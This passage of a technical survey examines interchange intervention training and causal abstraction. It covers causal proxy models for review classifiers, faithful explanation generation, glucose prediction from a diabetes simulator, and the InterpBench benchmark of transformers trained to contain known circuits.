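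Wu and colleagues measured how well the student does its tasks but did not report IIA, so we don't know how often the student responds to a new swap as the teacher does. The late alignment trains the student's lowest layers to represent states that the teacher reaches only after about ten layers, yet its GLUE score is as good as that of the other alignments. If the benefit came from copying the teacher's structure, the choice of layers would probably matter more, so the swaps may help mainly as extra training signal. However, the perplexities favour the full alignment, so the evidence is mixed.

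Even a perfect IIA would not make the student interpretable in the sense of the earlier case studies. When the causal model has a variable for the colour of a target, a high IIA lets a user reason about the network in terms of colour. Here the variable is a list of 768 numbers in the teacher, matched to a list in the student that has the same effect, and nobody knows what either list means. Researchers would still have to find the algorithm. A perfect student would make that easier, because an algorithm found in its six layers would also describe the teacher's twelve, at least for swaps at the aligned places.

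*Circuit Distillation* (2025) tests more directly whether internal structure has passed from teacher to student. It starts from a circuit that the teacher uses to keep track of entities in a text. The teacher's accuracy is 0.85, and the circuit on its own gets 0.81. Both networks have attention heads, which move information between words. The method pairs heads in the student with heads in the teacher's circuit, and training rewards similar activity in each pair. The student reached 0.82 and its circuit alone reached 0.79, so the matched heads can do most of the task by themselves. It is less certain that they do it the way the teacher does, because training rewarded similar activity and did not use swaps.

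### Predicting the effect of better food

Suppose a classifier gives two stars to a review that complains about the food and praises the service. A useful explanation would include the rating it would have given if the review had praised the food. Finding that rating requires the same review with only the opinion of the food changed, which is rarely available.

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second network, the proxy, to predict the classifier's answer to a changed review without seeing the changed text. The proxy starts as an exact copy of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. One loss trains the proxy to match the classifier's output on ordinary reviews. Another trains it to predict the classifier's output on changed reviews, and they built two versions of the proxy to do this.

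The input-based version uses a different new symbol for each possible change, such as "food becomes positive". The proxy reads the original review with this symbol attached and must give the output that the classifier gives on the changed review.

The hidden-state version uses IIT. In BERT, Wu and colleagues took the 768 numbers at the first position of layer 10 and gave each of four concepts a slice of 192. To represent better food, they ran the proxy on some other review that praises the food and copied its food slice into the run on the original. With $N$ for the classifier, $P^\theta$ for the proxy and $H_C$ for the slice of concept $C$, the loss for one example is

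$$
\ell_{\mathrm{hidden}} = \mathrm{CE}\Big( N(\tilde{x}),\; P^{\theta}_{H_C \leftarrow s}(x) \Big)
$$

where $x$ is the original review, $\tilde{x}$ is the changed one, and $s$ is the source. The source can be about a different restaurant and differ in every other respect, as long as it has the right opinion of the food. Since the copied slice is the only sign that anything has changed, the proxy has to learn to keep its information about food there. This version also has the multi-task classifier loss from the 2022 case studies.

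The target $N(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's ordinary output on an ordinary text. Unlike distillation, this training changes nothing inside the original network.

### Restaurant reviews with one opinion changed

The changed reviews come from CEBaB, a dataset built on 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them to change one opinion at a time, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Each text has a rating from one to five stars and a label of positive, negative or unknown for food, service, noise and ambiance. The rewritten reviews gave 19,684 training pairs. Because few datasets have such rewrites, Wu and colleagues also tried a substitute, pairing each original with a different real review that has the same labels for all but one concept. This gave 74,574 pairs.

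Wu and colleagues tested the proxy on human rewrites it hadn't seen. The true effect of a change is the classifier's output scores on the rewritten review minus its scores on the original, $N(\tilde{x}) - N(x)$. The proxy's estimate is its own output, under the swap or with the added symbol, minus $N(x)$. The error is the distance between the true and estimated effects, averaged over all test pairs. They used three distance measures. L2 counts both direction and size, cosine counts only direction, and the third counts only size.

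The next table gives the L2 errors, where lower is better. "Best earlier" is the lowest error of any previous method, none of which trained on changed reviews. In the GPT-3 method, GPT-3 writes the changed review and the original classifier rates it.

| Classifier | Best earlier | GPT-3, human pairs | Input-based, human pairs | Hidden-state, human pairs | GPT-3, sampled pairs | Input-based, sampled pairs | Hidden-state, sampled pairs |
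|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

As a baseline, using the BERT classifier's rating of a random training review as the estimate gives an error of 0.84. Both proxies do much better than the earlier methods, and the quality of the pairs matters a lot. Wu and colleagues' claim that both versions beat the best earlier result by a large margin in every setting is nearly true, but with sampled pairs, the hidden-state proxy for RoBERTa only ties with that result on the size of effects, at 0.45.

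Extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. S-Learner, an earlier method, predicts the four opinions and then imitates the classifier with a simple formula based on them. When Wu and colleagues added the changed reviews to its training data, its error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73.

The evidence that the swaps themselves help is weaker. Removing the swap loss from the hidden-state proxy for BERT raised its error from 0.45 to 0.79, while removing the multi-task loss raised it only to 0.47. Wu and colleagues conclude that IIT drives the result, but removing the swap loss also removes this version's only comparison between the proxy and the classifier's output on a changed review. The input-based version makes that comparison without swaps, and its errors are about the same as those of the full hidden-state version.

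The swaps add a known location for each concept. RoBERTa's error rose from 0.47 to 0.72 when the sources were random instead of having the right label, which confirms that the slices carry specific opinions. The location mattered, as it did in the grid world. Layer 10 worked best for BERT, layer 8 for RoBERTa and layer 12 for GPT-2, and wider slices did better than narrow ones. Wu and colleagues seem to have chosen these settings by their scores on the test reviews, which may make the hidden-state version look slightly better than it is.

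The separation between slices is incomplete. One can try to remove food's influence on BERT's ratings by always copying in a food slice from a review that doesn't mention food. Doing this weakened the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating by 57.5%, but it also changed the correlations for other concepts.

Wu and colleagues also traced which words affect the rating through each slice, using a review that complains about loud music and ugly decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. In a proxy trained without the multi-task loss, "loud" had the strongest negative effect through the noise slice, and "friendly" had a positive effect through the service slice, though "delicious" wrongly appeared there too. The complete hidden-state proxy did worse on the same review, with a total food score of −0.88 even though the review praises the pasta. A single review is not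 enough to show how common such mistakes are.

### Using the proxy instead of the original

If the proxy rates reviews as well as the classifier does, a company could simply use the proxy. Wu and colleagues compared the two with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each of the five ratings equal weight. The proxies in this table trained on human pairs:

| Architecture | Original classifier | Input-based proxy | Hidden-state proxy |
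|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The hidden-state proxy scores within a point of the original or exceeds it, so replacing the original with the proxy barely lowers performance on this task. The input-based proxy loses six points on the LSTM. With sampled pairs, the hidden-state proxy loses three points on BERT and four on the LSTM.

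The proxy's predictions are also more accurate when they are about the proxy itself. For BERT with human pairs, the hidden-state version's error falls from 0.45 to 0.38 when it predicts how its own rating changes after a review is rewritten. The input-based version's error falls less, from 0.45 to 0.42.

### Explanations in words

*CAuSE*, by Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), applies a swap loss to explanations in ordinary language. It explains classifiers that read an image and a text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. A language model can easily write a *plausible* explanation of such a decision, meaning one that resembles what a person would say, but that explanation may have nothing to do with how the classifier reached the decision. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the classifier's actual reasoning.

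The original classifier has two parts, an encoder that turns the image and text into one list of numbers, and a small network, the head, that turns the list into a label. Both stay fixed. The explanation then takes the following route:

1. A small network converts the encoder's list into a form that GPT-2 small can take as its first input.
2. GPT-2 writes the label and a reason, such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".
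3. During training, another small network adds up GPT-2's word scores over the whole sentence and converts the total back into a list of the original length.
4. A second head, with the same structure as the original one, predicts the label from that list.

With $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the original and second heads and $W_1$ and $W_2$ for their weights, the training loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(h_1 \,\|\, h_2\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(h_1^{\mathrm{swap}} \,\|\, h_2^{\mathrm{swap}}\big) + \lVert W_1 - W_2 \rVert
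$$

The first term trains GPT-2 on reference explanations, which people wrote for two of the datasets and GPT-4o drafted for the memes. The other terms train the second head to agree with the original head on ordinary inputs and under swaps, and to keep its weights similar to the original's.

Each swap covers a random 20% of the neurons in the original head and the same neurons in the second. The authors calculate that after 111 steps, all 557,440 neurons have almost certainly been swapped at least once. Unlike the aligned numbers in the grid world, which stood for something definite such as a colour, a random fifth of a head has no particular meaning, and the correct response to a swap is whatever the original head does. Passing these swaps shows that the second head works like the original, which the penalty on different weights already encourages, but it doesn't show what either head computes.

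The swaps are also never applied to the written explanation, but the paper argues that they affect it indirectly. It reasons that if two identical heads agree under all swaps, their input lists must be the same, so GPT-2 must have preserved everything in the encoder's list. The proof covers an idealised case with two neurons and fixed, equal weights. The second head receives information from GPT-2's scores for its entire vocabulary, including words that GPT-2 never writes, whereas a person sees only the finished sentence. That sentence could therefore leave out the real reason even if GPT-2 preserved the whole list.

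### How faithful the sentences are

The faithfulness test changes the encoder's list until the original head switches to another label, then checks whether the explainer switches too. The changed list sometimes leads GPT-2 to write text that contains no label, so the overall score is the harmonic mean of the agreement score and the share of usable outputs.

They tested four classifiers on three datasets, comparing *CAuSE* with a version trained only on reference explanations and another that also imitated the classifier's labels. *CAuSE* had the highest combined score in 10 of the 12 cases, by half a point to 34 points. In one of the other two, FLAVA on memes, it scored 25.06, while the version that imitated labels scored 45.23.

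The largest gain in the combined score, from 18.16 to 52.65, was for a classifier based on CLIP, again on memes. The score increased because the share of usable outputs rose from 10% to 50%, even though agreement among the usable outputs fell from 83.00 to 55.40. All results come from one random seed and about 1,000 test examples per dataset. No comparison removes the swap loss while keeping the penalty on different weights, so how much the swaps contribute is unknown.

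*CAuSE*'s explanations usually resemble the reference explanations less than those of the version trained only on the references. The authors see this as a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, since a classifier need not reason as people do. In their best example, the classifier answers "yes" when asked whether a photograph shows a storm, and *CAuSE* writes "yes because it is black and white". This may have exposed a shortcut, but the paper doesn't report testing the classifier on a colour version of the scene, which would be needed to find out.

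Two annotators rated 150 explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they justified the classifier's answer. *CAuSE* averaged 2.49 and the version trained only on reference explanations averaged 2.29, so neither was very convincing.

### What a second model can say about the first

One of the memes is antisemitic. The classifier correctly labels it offensive, but *CAuSE* explains the label by saying that the meme promotes stereotypes about Muslims. Either the classifier misread the meme and the explanation is faithful, or the explainer generated a reason the classifier didn't use. The faithfulness tests can't distinguish these cases because they only check whether the two models agree on the label.

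The claim for the causal proxies is narrower and easier to check. They predict what the classifier would output if a review were changed, and anyone with a rewritten review can test the prediction by running the classifier on it. They can't show how the classifier reaches its output, because they are trained only to match its outputs, and a classifier that works differently could produce the same ones.

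When Wu and colleagues performed the hidden-state swaps on the original BERT classifier, the error was 0.80, compared with 0.45 for the proxy. The original evidently doesn't use those 192 numbers for food in the way the proxy does. So if "delicious" affects the proxy's rating through its food slice, it may not affect the original's rating in the same way, even though the two models began with the same weights and give similar ratings.

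There is more reason to think that distillation describes the original network's internal workings, because its training targets come from changes to the teacher's own states. This is only partly true of *CAuSE*, which swaps states in the classifier's head but not in the encoder, where the image and text first combine.

A proxy may not be necessary for questions about behaviour alone. The GPT-3 method runs the rewritten review through the original classifier, so any error comes from the rewriting. It did about as well as the proxies when its prompt contained human rewrites, and newer language models would probably rewrite reviews better. The hidden-state proxy makes most sense as a replacement for the original classifier. A swap in its food slice then acts on the network that produces the rating, although with a remaining error of 0.38, the swap only approximates the effect of rewriting the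 review.

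## Blood glucose prediction: a physiological simulator as the causal model

Physiologists model parts of the human body with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) uses a set of these equations as the causal model for IIT. The network predicts the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. People with this condition don't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. A simulator generated all the patients in the experiment, along with the glucose values that the network had to predict.

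The practical aim is a network small enough to run on a wearable device such as an insulin pump, where a full simulator may require too much computation.

### Thirteen equations without loops

The simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin control. Esponera and Cinà used an open-source copy of the 2008 version, because the official releases of 2013 and 2017 have no academic licence. It tracks 13 quantities:

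| Variables | What they represent |
|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Glucose from the meal: solid in the stomach, liquid in the stomach, in the intestine |
| $x_4$, $x_5$ | Glucose in the blood plasma and in slower tissues |
| $x_{13}$ | Glucose under the skin |
| $x_{11}$, $x_{12}$ | Two forms of injected insulin under the skin |
| $x_6$, $x_{10}$ | Insulin in the plasma and in the liver |
| $x_7$, $x_8$, $x_9$ | Insulin between the cells, and the insulin signal with its delays |

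Two pairs of these variables depend on each other. For glucose in plasma and tissue, the equations are

$$
\frac{dx_4}{dt} = P + R - U_1 - E - k_1 x_4 + k_2 x_5, \qquad \frac{dx_5}{dt} = -U_2 + k_1 x_4 - k_2 x_5
$$

where $P$ is production by the body, $R$ is absorption from the meal, $E$ is loss through the kidneys, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the glucose that the body uses without and with insulin. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ move glucose back and forth between plasma and tissue. Insulin moves between plasma and liver in the same way.

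A simulator handles such loops by taking many small time steps, so that plasma glucose at one moment affects tissue glucose at the next. Esponera and Cinà's network computes its prediction in a single step. To match the network, they compressed the simulator's time steps into one, which made $x_4$ and $x_5$ parents of each other. They made the causal model acyclic again by deleting the term $k_1 x_4$ from the equation for $x_5$ and the matching term from the equation for liver insulin.

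After the deletions, the plasma equation still subtracts $k_1 x_4$ for glucose that moves from the blood into the tissues, but that glucose never arrives there. The FDA's acceptance of the original simulator doesn't extend to this amended version.

### One module for each variable

The network has 13 modules, one for each variable, with connections that follow the causal model. Each module is a single layer of 128 or 256 units. The alignment pairs $x_1$ with the first module, $x_2$ with the second, and so on. Each module should represent its variable's value at the prediction time.

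Ordinary training optimizes only the final glucose prediction, so the wiring alone does not give the modules these meanings. The comparison model is the same network trained without the swaps, which isolates their effect.

Esponera and Cinà also built a version that keeps both loops. It merges the modules for $x_4$ and $x_5$ into one, and those for $x_6$ and $x_10$ into another. This breaks the rule that different variables need separate neurons. If only $x_4$ is swapped in from the source in the causal model, the network has no matching swap, because swapping the shared module also swaps $x_5$.

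Esponera and Cinà generated 200 virtual patients, 183 of them adults, and used 160 for training and the other 40 for validation. The test set was the simulator's 30 original patients: 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults. The test therefore also measures how well a network trained mostly on adults transfers to younger patients.

The simulator describes each patient with 51 constants, such as the rate at which the stomach empties, and 13 starting values. The network receives none of the constants. Its 20 inputs are nine of the starting values, nine glucose readings from before the meal, the carbohydrates eaten and the insulin dose. Esponera and Cinà wanted to use only inputs that one could reasonably measure, but the nine starting values include the amount of insulin in the liver, which an insulin pump can't measure.

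### Squared error instead of matching labels

The network and the causal model both output a number here, and two computed glucose values almost never agree to the last decimal, so IIA would be close to zero even for an excellent network. Esponera and Cinà therefore measure how far apart the two numbers are. For swaps of a variable $V$ over $n$ pairs of patients, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_V(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,\,x')} \Big( C_{V \leftarrow x'}(x) - N^{\theta}_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow x'}(x) \Big)^2
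$$

Suppose the base patient's glucose should be 160 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) after the meal, and 190 when the intestinal glucose value is taken from a source patient who ate more. A network that predicts 180 after the swap has an error of 10, which adds 100 to the sum of squared errors. A classification loss would count the same prediction as wrong regardless of how far off it was.

Unlike cross-entropy, squared error can reach exactly zero, so the zero-loss guarantee is attainable in principle, but not in this experiment, because the simulator uses 51 constants that the network isn't given. Two patients with identical inputs can have different constants and different glucose curves, yet the network has to give both the same prediction. The experiment can therefore show only approximate abstraction, with an average error in mg/dL. That average can hide large errors on individual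 patients, and someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

### Errors with and without the swaps

IIT slightly lowered the error at all four prediction times. The main measure is root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the same units as glucose. With IIT and 256 units per module, RMSE was about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes. The paper's text mistakenly reports these two figures as the reductions that IIT achieved. The actual reductions across the four times were between about 0.5 and 1.6 mg/dL, while diabetic patients' glucose typically ranges from 40 to 400 mg/dL.

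At 120 minutes, the mean squared error fell from 704.50 to 642.95, a drop of 61.55, not the 128.34 reported in the text. The RMSE fell from about 26.5 to 25.4 mg/dL. Esponera and Cinà also found that with IIT, results varied less between training runs and more predictions fell in the clinically acceptable zones of the Clarke error grid, which grades errors by how much harm they could do.

These results are for the amended simulator. With the original simulator as the causal model, IIT did worse than ordinary training in several comparisons, and sign and copying errors in the published figures make the overall pattern hard to judge. The paper's comparison with earlier glucose predictors is also hard to judge, because the scores listed there for its own network don't match the detailed results.

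So the swaps probably help a little when the causal model and the network have the same shape. The experiment is weaker evidence that IIT improves glucose prediction in general.

### Splitting the loss by variable

Each swap replaces one variable, so the loss can be split into 13 parts, one per variable. If swaps of intestinal glucose produce small errors and swaps of liver insulin produce large ones, the network has captured the role of intestinal glucose better than that of liver insulin. Esponera and Cinà propose this breakdown as an explanation that could show clinicians which parts of the physiology they can trust the network to represent.

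Most modules in the paper's results had nearly identical losses. The paper highlights the higher median loss for $x_{13}$, glucose under the skin, but that module's mean loss was lower than the other modules' at 30, 45 and 60 minutes. The figures come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence about which variables are hard to learn.

Similar losses don't necessarily mean that the network has learned all the variables equally well. A swap loss also contains the network's ordinary prediction error. Imagine a network with an ordinary error of 25 mg/dL that ignores one module completely. If swapping that variable typically changes the simulator's glucose by 5 mg/dL, and the two errors are unrelated, the loss is

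$$
25^2 + 5^2 = 650
$$

compared with 625 for a network that uses the module perfectly but has the same ordinary error. The difference is easy to miss. To interpret a module's loss, one has to know how much the swap changes the causal model's output, just as one needs a baseline for IIA.

### When the causal model is wrong

IIT doesn't test whether the causal model is correct. Esponera and Cinà state that if the starting knowledge is flawed, the method doesn't guarantee a correct network, and training aligns the network with the flawed model. A low swap loss then shows only that the network has reproduced the model's errors.

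The 2008 simulator has known errors of this kind. It produced too few lows compared with clinical trials, and *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* gives this as the reason for the 2013 revision. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in the simulator but by 50 in a real patient at risk of a low. If that patient starts at 150 and takes two units, the simulator and a network with zero loss would both predict a safe 90, but the patient's glucose would drop to a dangerous 50.

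Other errors would appear only in new uses, such as an experiment that includes meals other than breakfast. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, although real insulin sensitivity changes during the day.

How much the objection matters depends on what the network is for. If it is meant to be a faster copy of the simulator, it should reproduce the simulator's errors, and users can apply the same cautions to both. But it needs evidence from outside the simulator if it is meant to model patients.

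Held-out patients can supply that evidence only if their glucose values come from a source other than the simulator. The amended simulator also computed the correct answers for Esponera and Cinà's 30 test patients, so they can't supply it. *Hybrid2 Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 143 exercise sessions by 78 real people with type 1 diabetes. The 2013 simulator poorly predicted their glucose in the half hour after exercise, partly because it omits processes that exercise triggers.

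A second check is to train an unconstrained network on the same real data. If it predicts much better than the IIT network, the causal model may be introducing errors. But people usually take insulin with meals, in proportion to the carbohydrates, so the unconstrained network may also predict well without learning the separate effects of insulin and carbohydrates.

Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, show that a forecaster with lower prediction error can be worse at choosing insulin doses. They compared an LSTM with the rule-based forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin system, on ten virtual adults from the same open-source simulator. On held-out data, the LSTM's error at 30 minutes was 11.57 mg/dL, compared with 18.46 for Loop. When each forecaster was used to choose insulin doses, the LSTM kept glucose in the healthy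 range 77.14% of the time, compared with 86.20% for Loop. Given only insulin or only carbohydrates, the LSTM underestimated the effect or got its direction wrong.

Testing one input at a time reveals errors that overall accuracy doesn't show. The simulator supplied the true effects in Lee and colleagues' study, but for real patients they have to come from experiments or settled medical knowledge.

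Researchers can also test models on new kinds of patients. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) studies models that combine a mechanism with learned parts, and notes that models can fit past records equally well yet disagree about treatments that such patients never received. Once some similar patients receive the treatment, researchers can compare the earlier predictions with the outcomes. In Cao's simulations of weight change after stopping an obesity drug, this back-testing rejected the uncorrected mechanism every time.

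### Asking less of the causal model

When a causal model is doubtful, one option is to let the network correct it. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) assumes the equations may be incomplete and trains neural components to fill in what they miss. But this freedom can make the network worse at predicting the effects of interventions. Zou and colleagues tested whether networks could identify which of three changes, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, would give the highest glucose. Most of their hybrid and unconstrained networks did no better than chance.

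Zou and colleagues fixed much of this with a loss that uses only the ranking of the three changes. More carbohydrate should mean higher glucose, but the loss doesn't specify how much higher. Ranking errors fell sharply, and over a wide range of loss weights the hybrid networks predicted real glucose as well as before. IIT trains the network to match the simulator's exact output after every swap, so the network can learn more from the simulator, including more of its errors.

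*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (Conan, 2025), a master's thesis from ETH Zürich, presents IIT as a way to train in another modest kind of knowledge, which variables don't matter. The source input differs from the base only in irrelevant variables. Training copies a layer's state from source to base and penalizes any change in the network's output. The thesis doesn't test this version, since its experiments use other methods, including probes and ablation.

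Penalizing changes in the output matches the original method only for some swaps. In the addition example, the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (2, 2, 5) both have *a* + *b* = 4, so swapping that sum should leave the output unchanged. When the sums differ, the output should change, but the penalty would train the network to keep it the same. Geiger and colleagues take the target from the causal model, which gives the right output in both cases.

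Conan's version also constrains the inside of the network less than it seems to. If the swap replaces a whole layer and no other path leads around it, nothing from the base survives, and the output is simply the network's ordinary output on the source:

$$
N_{H \leftarrow x'}(x) = N(x')
$$

The penalty then only requires two inputs to give the same output, which one could train without any swap. In the glucose experiment, by contrast, each swap replaces the value of one of 13 modules, and two patients almost never have exactly the same value. Nearly every swap should therefore change the prediction, by an amount the simulator determines.

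## InterpBench: transformers trained to contain only a known circuit

*InterpBench*, by Gupta, Arcuschin, Kwa and Garriga-Alonso (2024), is a collection of 86 small transformers made to test interpretability tools. Each has a circuit that its makers chose before training. Any algorithm will do for this purpose, as long as the network really uses it, whereas the network in the glucose experiment could only be as good as the physiology in the simulator.

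This purpose requires more from the training than the earlier applications did, since those only needed the aligned states to play the right role. A tool that looks for a circuit also examines every other component, so researchers can judge whether its output is correct only if those other components do nothing for the task.

### Circuits that nobody can verify

Researchers have worked out some circuits in ordinary language models by hand. The best known is in GPT-2 small and performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Developers of automatic circuit finders have often treated this circuit as the correct answer when testing their tools.

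Gupta and colleagues used interchange interventions to check the handmade circuit against which tools are scored. For each component they measured the *node effect*, the share of swaps after which the model no longer gives the correct output for the base input. Components in the handmade circuit had an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for most of the others, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. One component in the first layer, which the circuit's discoverers had not studied, had an effect of 99.9%. A tool that reported this component would get a lower score, although it might well be right to include it.

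### Programs compiled into weights

One way to get a network with a known circuit is to write its weights directly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformers. A transformer layer combines attention heads with a small feed-forward network called an MLP, which, unlike the heads, processes each position in the text separately. The heads and the MLP both read from the *residual stream*, a list of numbers at each position, and add their results to it. RASP has one type of instruction that an MLP can carry out and another that an attention head can.

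The compiler's running example computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An MLP computes the second row, and an attention head in the next layer averages it over the current position and all earlier ones. The residual stream has 14 numbers per position, 12 for the input and one for each computed row. The compiler reserves separate space for every variable, so anyone who knows the program can find each variable in the network. The architecture requires an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end, but neither does anything in this network.

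Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their internal state. A tool could find the circuit just by listing the components that aren't zero, and that success would be little evidence of how it performs on a language model. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not a full validation.

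They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but it used a different method from the compiled version. The compiled version stored each item's target position by marking one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. *InterpBench* points out that compression also leaves components that do nothing unchanged.

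Gupta and colleagues instead use the compiled network as the causal model and train a new transformer to match it. Gradient descent sets all the weights, and the swaps are supposed to keep the circuit the same as the compiled network's.

### A gap in plain IIT

Plain IIT is not enough to make a transformer contain only a known circuit, because it never swaps unaligned components. *InterpBench* illustrates the problem with a causal model that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which is aligned.

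Suppose the three nodes hold 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*, and the network adds them up. The last two cancel, so the output is always correct. With *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 4 as the source, swapping the aligned node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, exactly as in the causal model. IIA is 100%, yet the second and third nodes, which the answer key lists as irrelevant, can each change the output. For example, swapping the second node gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should still be 5.

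An unaligned node can also compute part of the output. Suppose the aligned node holds only *x*, the second node multiplies it by 3, and the output adds 2. Swapping the aligned node still gives 14, because the second node recalculates from the new value. IIT allows this, but a tool that correctly reported the second node would be marked wrong under the answer key.

### The strictness loss

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds swaps of unaligned components. Such a swap should have no effect, so the target is simply the correct output for the base input. With $y_x$ for that output and $U$ for an unaligned component, the strictness loss is

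$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}}(\theta) = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{Loss}\Big( y_x,\; N^{\theta}_{U \leftarrow x'}(x) \Big)
$$

In the network with the cancelling pair, swapping the second node gives 8 instead of 5, which adds 9 to a squared-error loss. In the other network, the same swap gives 14, which adds 81. Training therefore discourages both solutions.

The full algorithm has three parts, each with its own update of the weights:

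```
given: causal model C, network N with weights θ, alignment Π,
       loss weights α (task), β (swap) and γ (strictness)

for each base input x with correct output y, and source input x':

    choose a variable V of the causal model
    target = output of C on x, with V taken from x'
    output = output of N on x, with Π(V) taken from x'
    change θ by one gradient step that lowers β · Loss(target, output)

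    choose a component U that is aligned with no variable
    output = output of N on x, with U taken from x'
    change θ by one gradient step that lowers γ · Loss(y, output)

    output = ordinary output of N on x
    change θ by one gradient step that lowers α · Loss(y, output)
```

Strict accuracy measures the second part, as IIA measures the first. It is the share of swaps of unaligned components that leave the output unchanged.

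The strictness loss only forces unaligned components to make the same contribution whatever the input, at least for inputs like those in training, and that contribution can be nonzero. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters for the ablation tests below.

### Building the collection

According to *InterpBench*, 85 of its 86 models come from compiled programs, and the remaining model does the name-prediction task. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection called TracrBench. Two papers from 2026 that reuse the InterpBench models count 84 program-based models and two for name prediction. The paper evaluates 16 program-based models and one name-prediction model, and the other 69 models came later.

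The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are left unaligned. Each head in the causal model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP corresponds to the MLP in that layer. Training used between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs per task, with the compiled network's outputs as the correct answers. The researchers kept training each of the 16 models until IIA and strict accuracy both reached 100% on separate validation data. This usually took one to eight hours on a single RTX A6000 graphics card.

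For name prediction, InterpBench uses a simplified version of the circuit found by hand in GPT-2 as the causal model, with three steps. The first finds the position of a repeated name, the second passes on which name to suppress, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. The network has six layers with four heads each, and each step corresponds to an entire layer. The answer key therefore identifies the layer that performs each step, but not the heads.

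The name-prediction model can take much more compute to train. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a new model of the same size, trained with the same three losses. After a search for good loss weights, the final training run took 70 hours on an H100, a much faster card.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses SIIT to produce pairs of networks that are known to implement the same program. The networks have two to six layers and use 32 to 2,048 numbers per position.

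### Node effects with and without strictness

To measure the effect of the extra loss, Gupta and colleagues trained the same 16 networks again with the strictness weight set to zero, which is plain IIT. In the IIT networks, several unaligned components had large node effects, even though IIA was 100%. In the SIIT networks, the median effect of unaligned components was zero for every task, and the largest effect was 9%. In most of the networks, every component of the circuit had an effect of 100%.

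The name-prediction model shows the same separation. Each component of its circuit changed the output in at least 48% of swaps, and no other component did so in more than 0.1%.

In the network that returns its input unchanged, at least one component labeled as part of the circuit had no effect, which suggests that the labels aren't always right.

These results confirm that SIIT training worked on new inputs, but the tests use the same kind of swap as the training, so a network could pass because it had adapted to that particular intervention. A better check is to remove components in a different way.

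### Removing components instead of swapping them

Gupta and colleagues tried two other ablations. *Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over the dataset, and *zero ablation* replaces it with zeros. They applied each to one component at a time, and then to all unaligned components at once. The next table gives results for seven of the 16 networks. The "one component" columns show the largest effect of any single unaligned component, and the last two columns show the network's accuracy with all unaligned components ablated. All figures are percentages.

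| Case | Task | One component, swap | One component, mean | One component, zero | Accuracy, all at mean | Accuracy, all at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fraction of "x" so far | 9 | 9 | 42.8 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| 4 | Fraction of opening minus fraction of closing tokens | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 52.5 | 24.8 |
| 8 | Return the input unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| 19 | Remove consecutive duplicates | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 82.9 | 52.7 |
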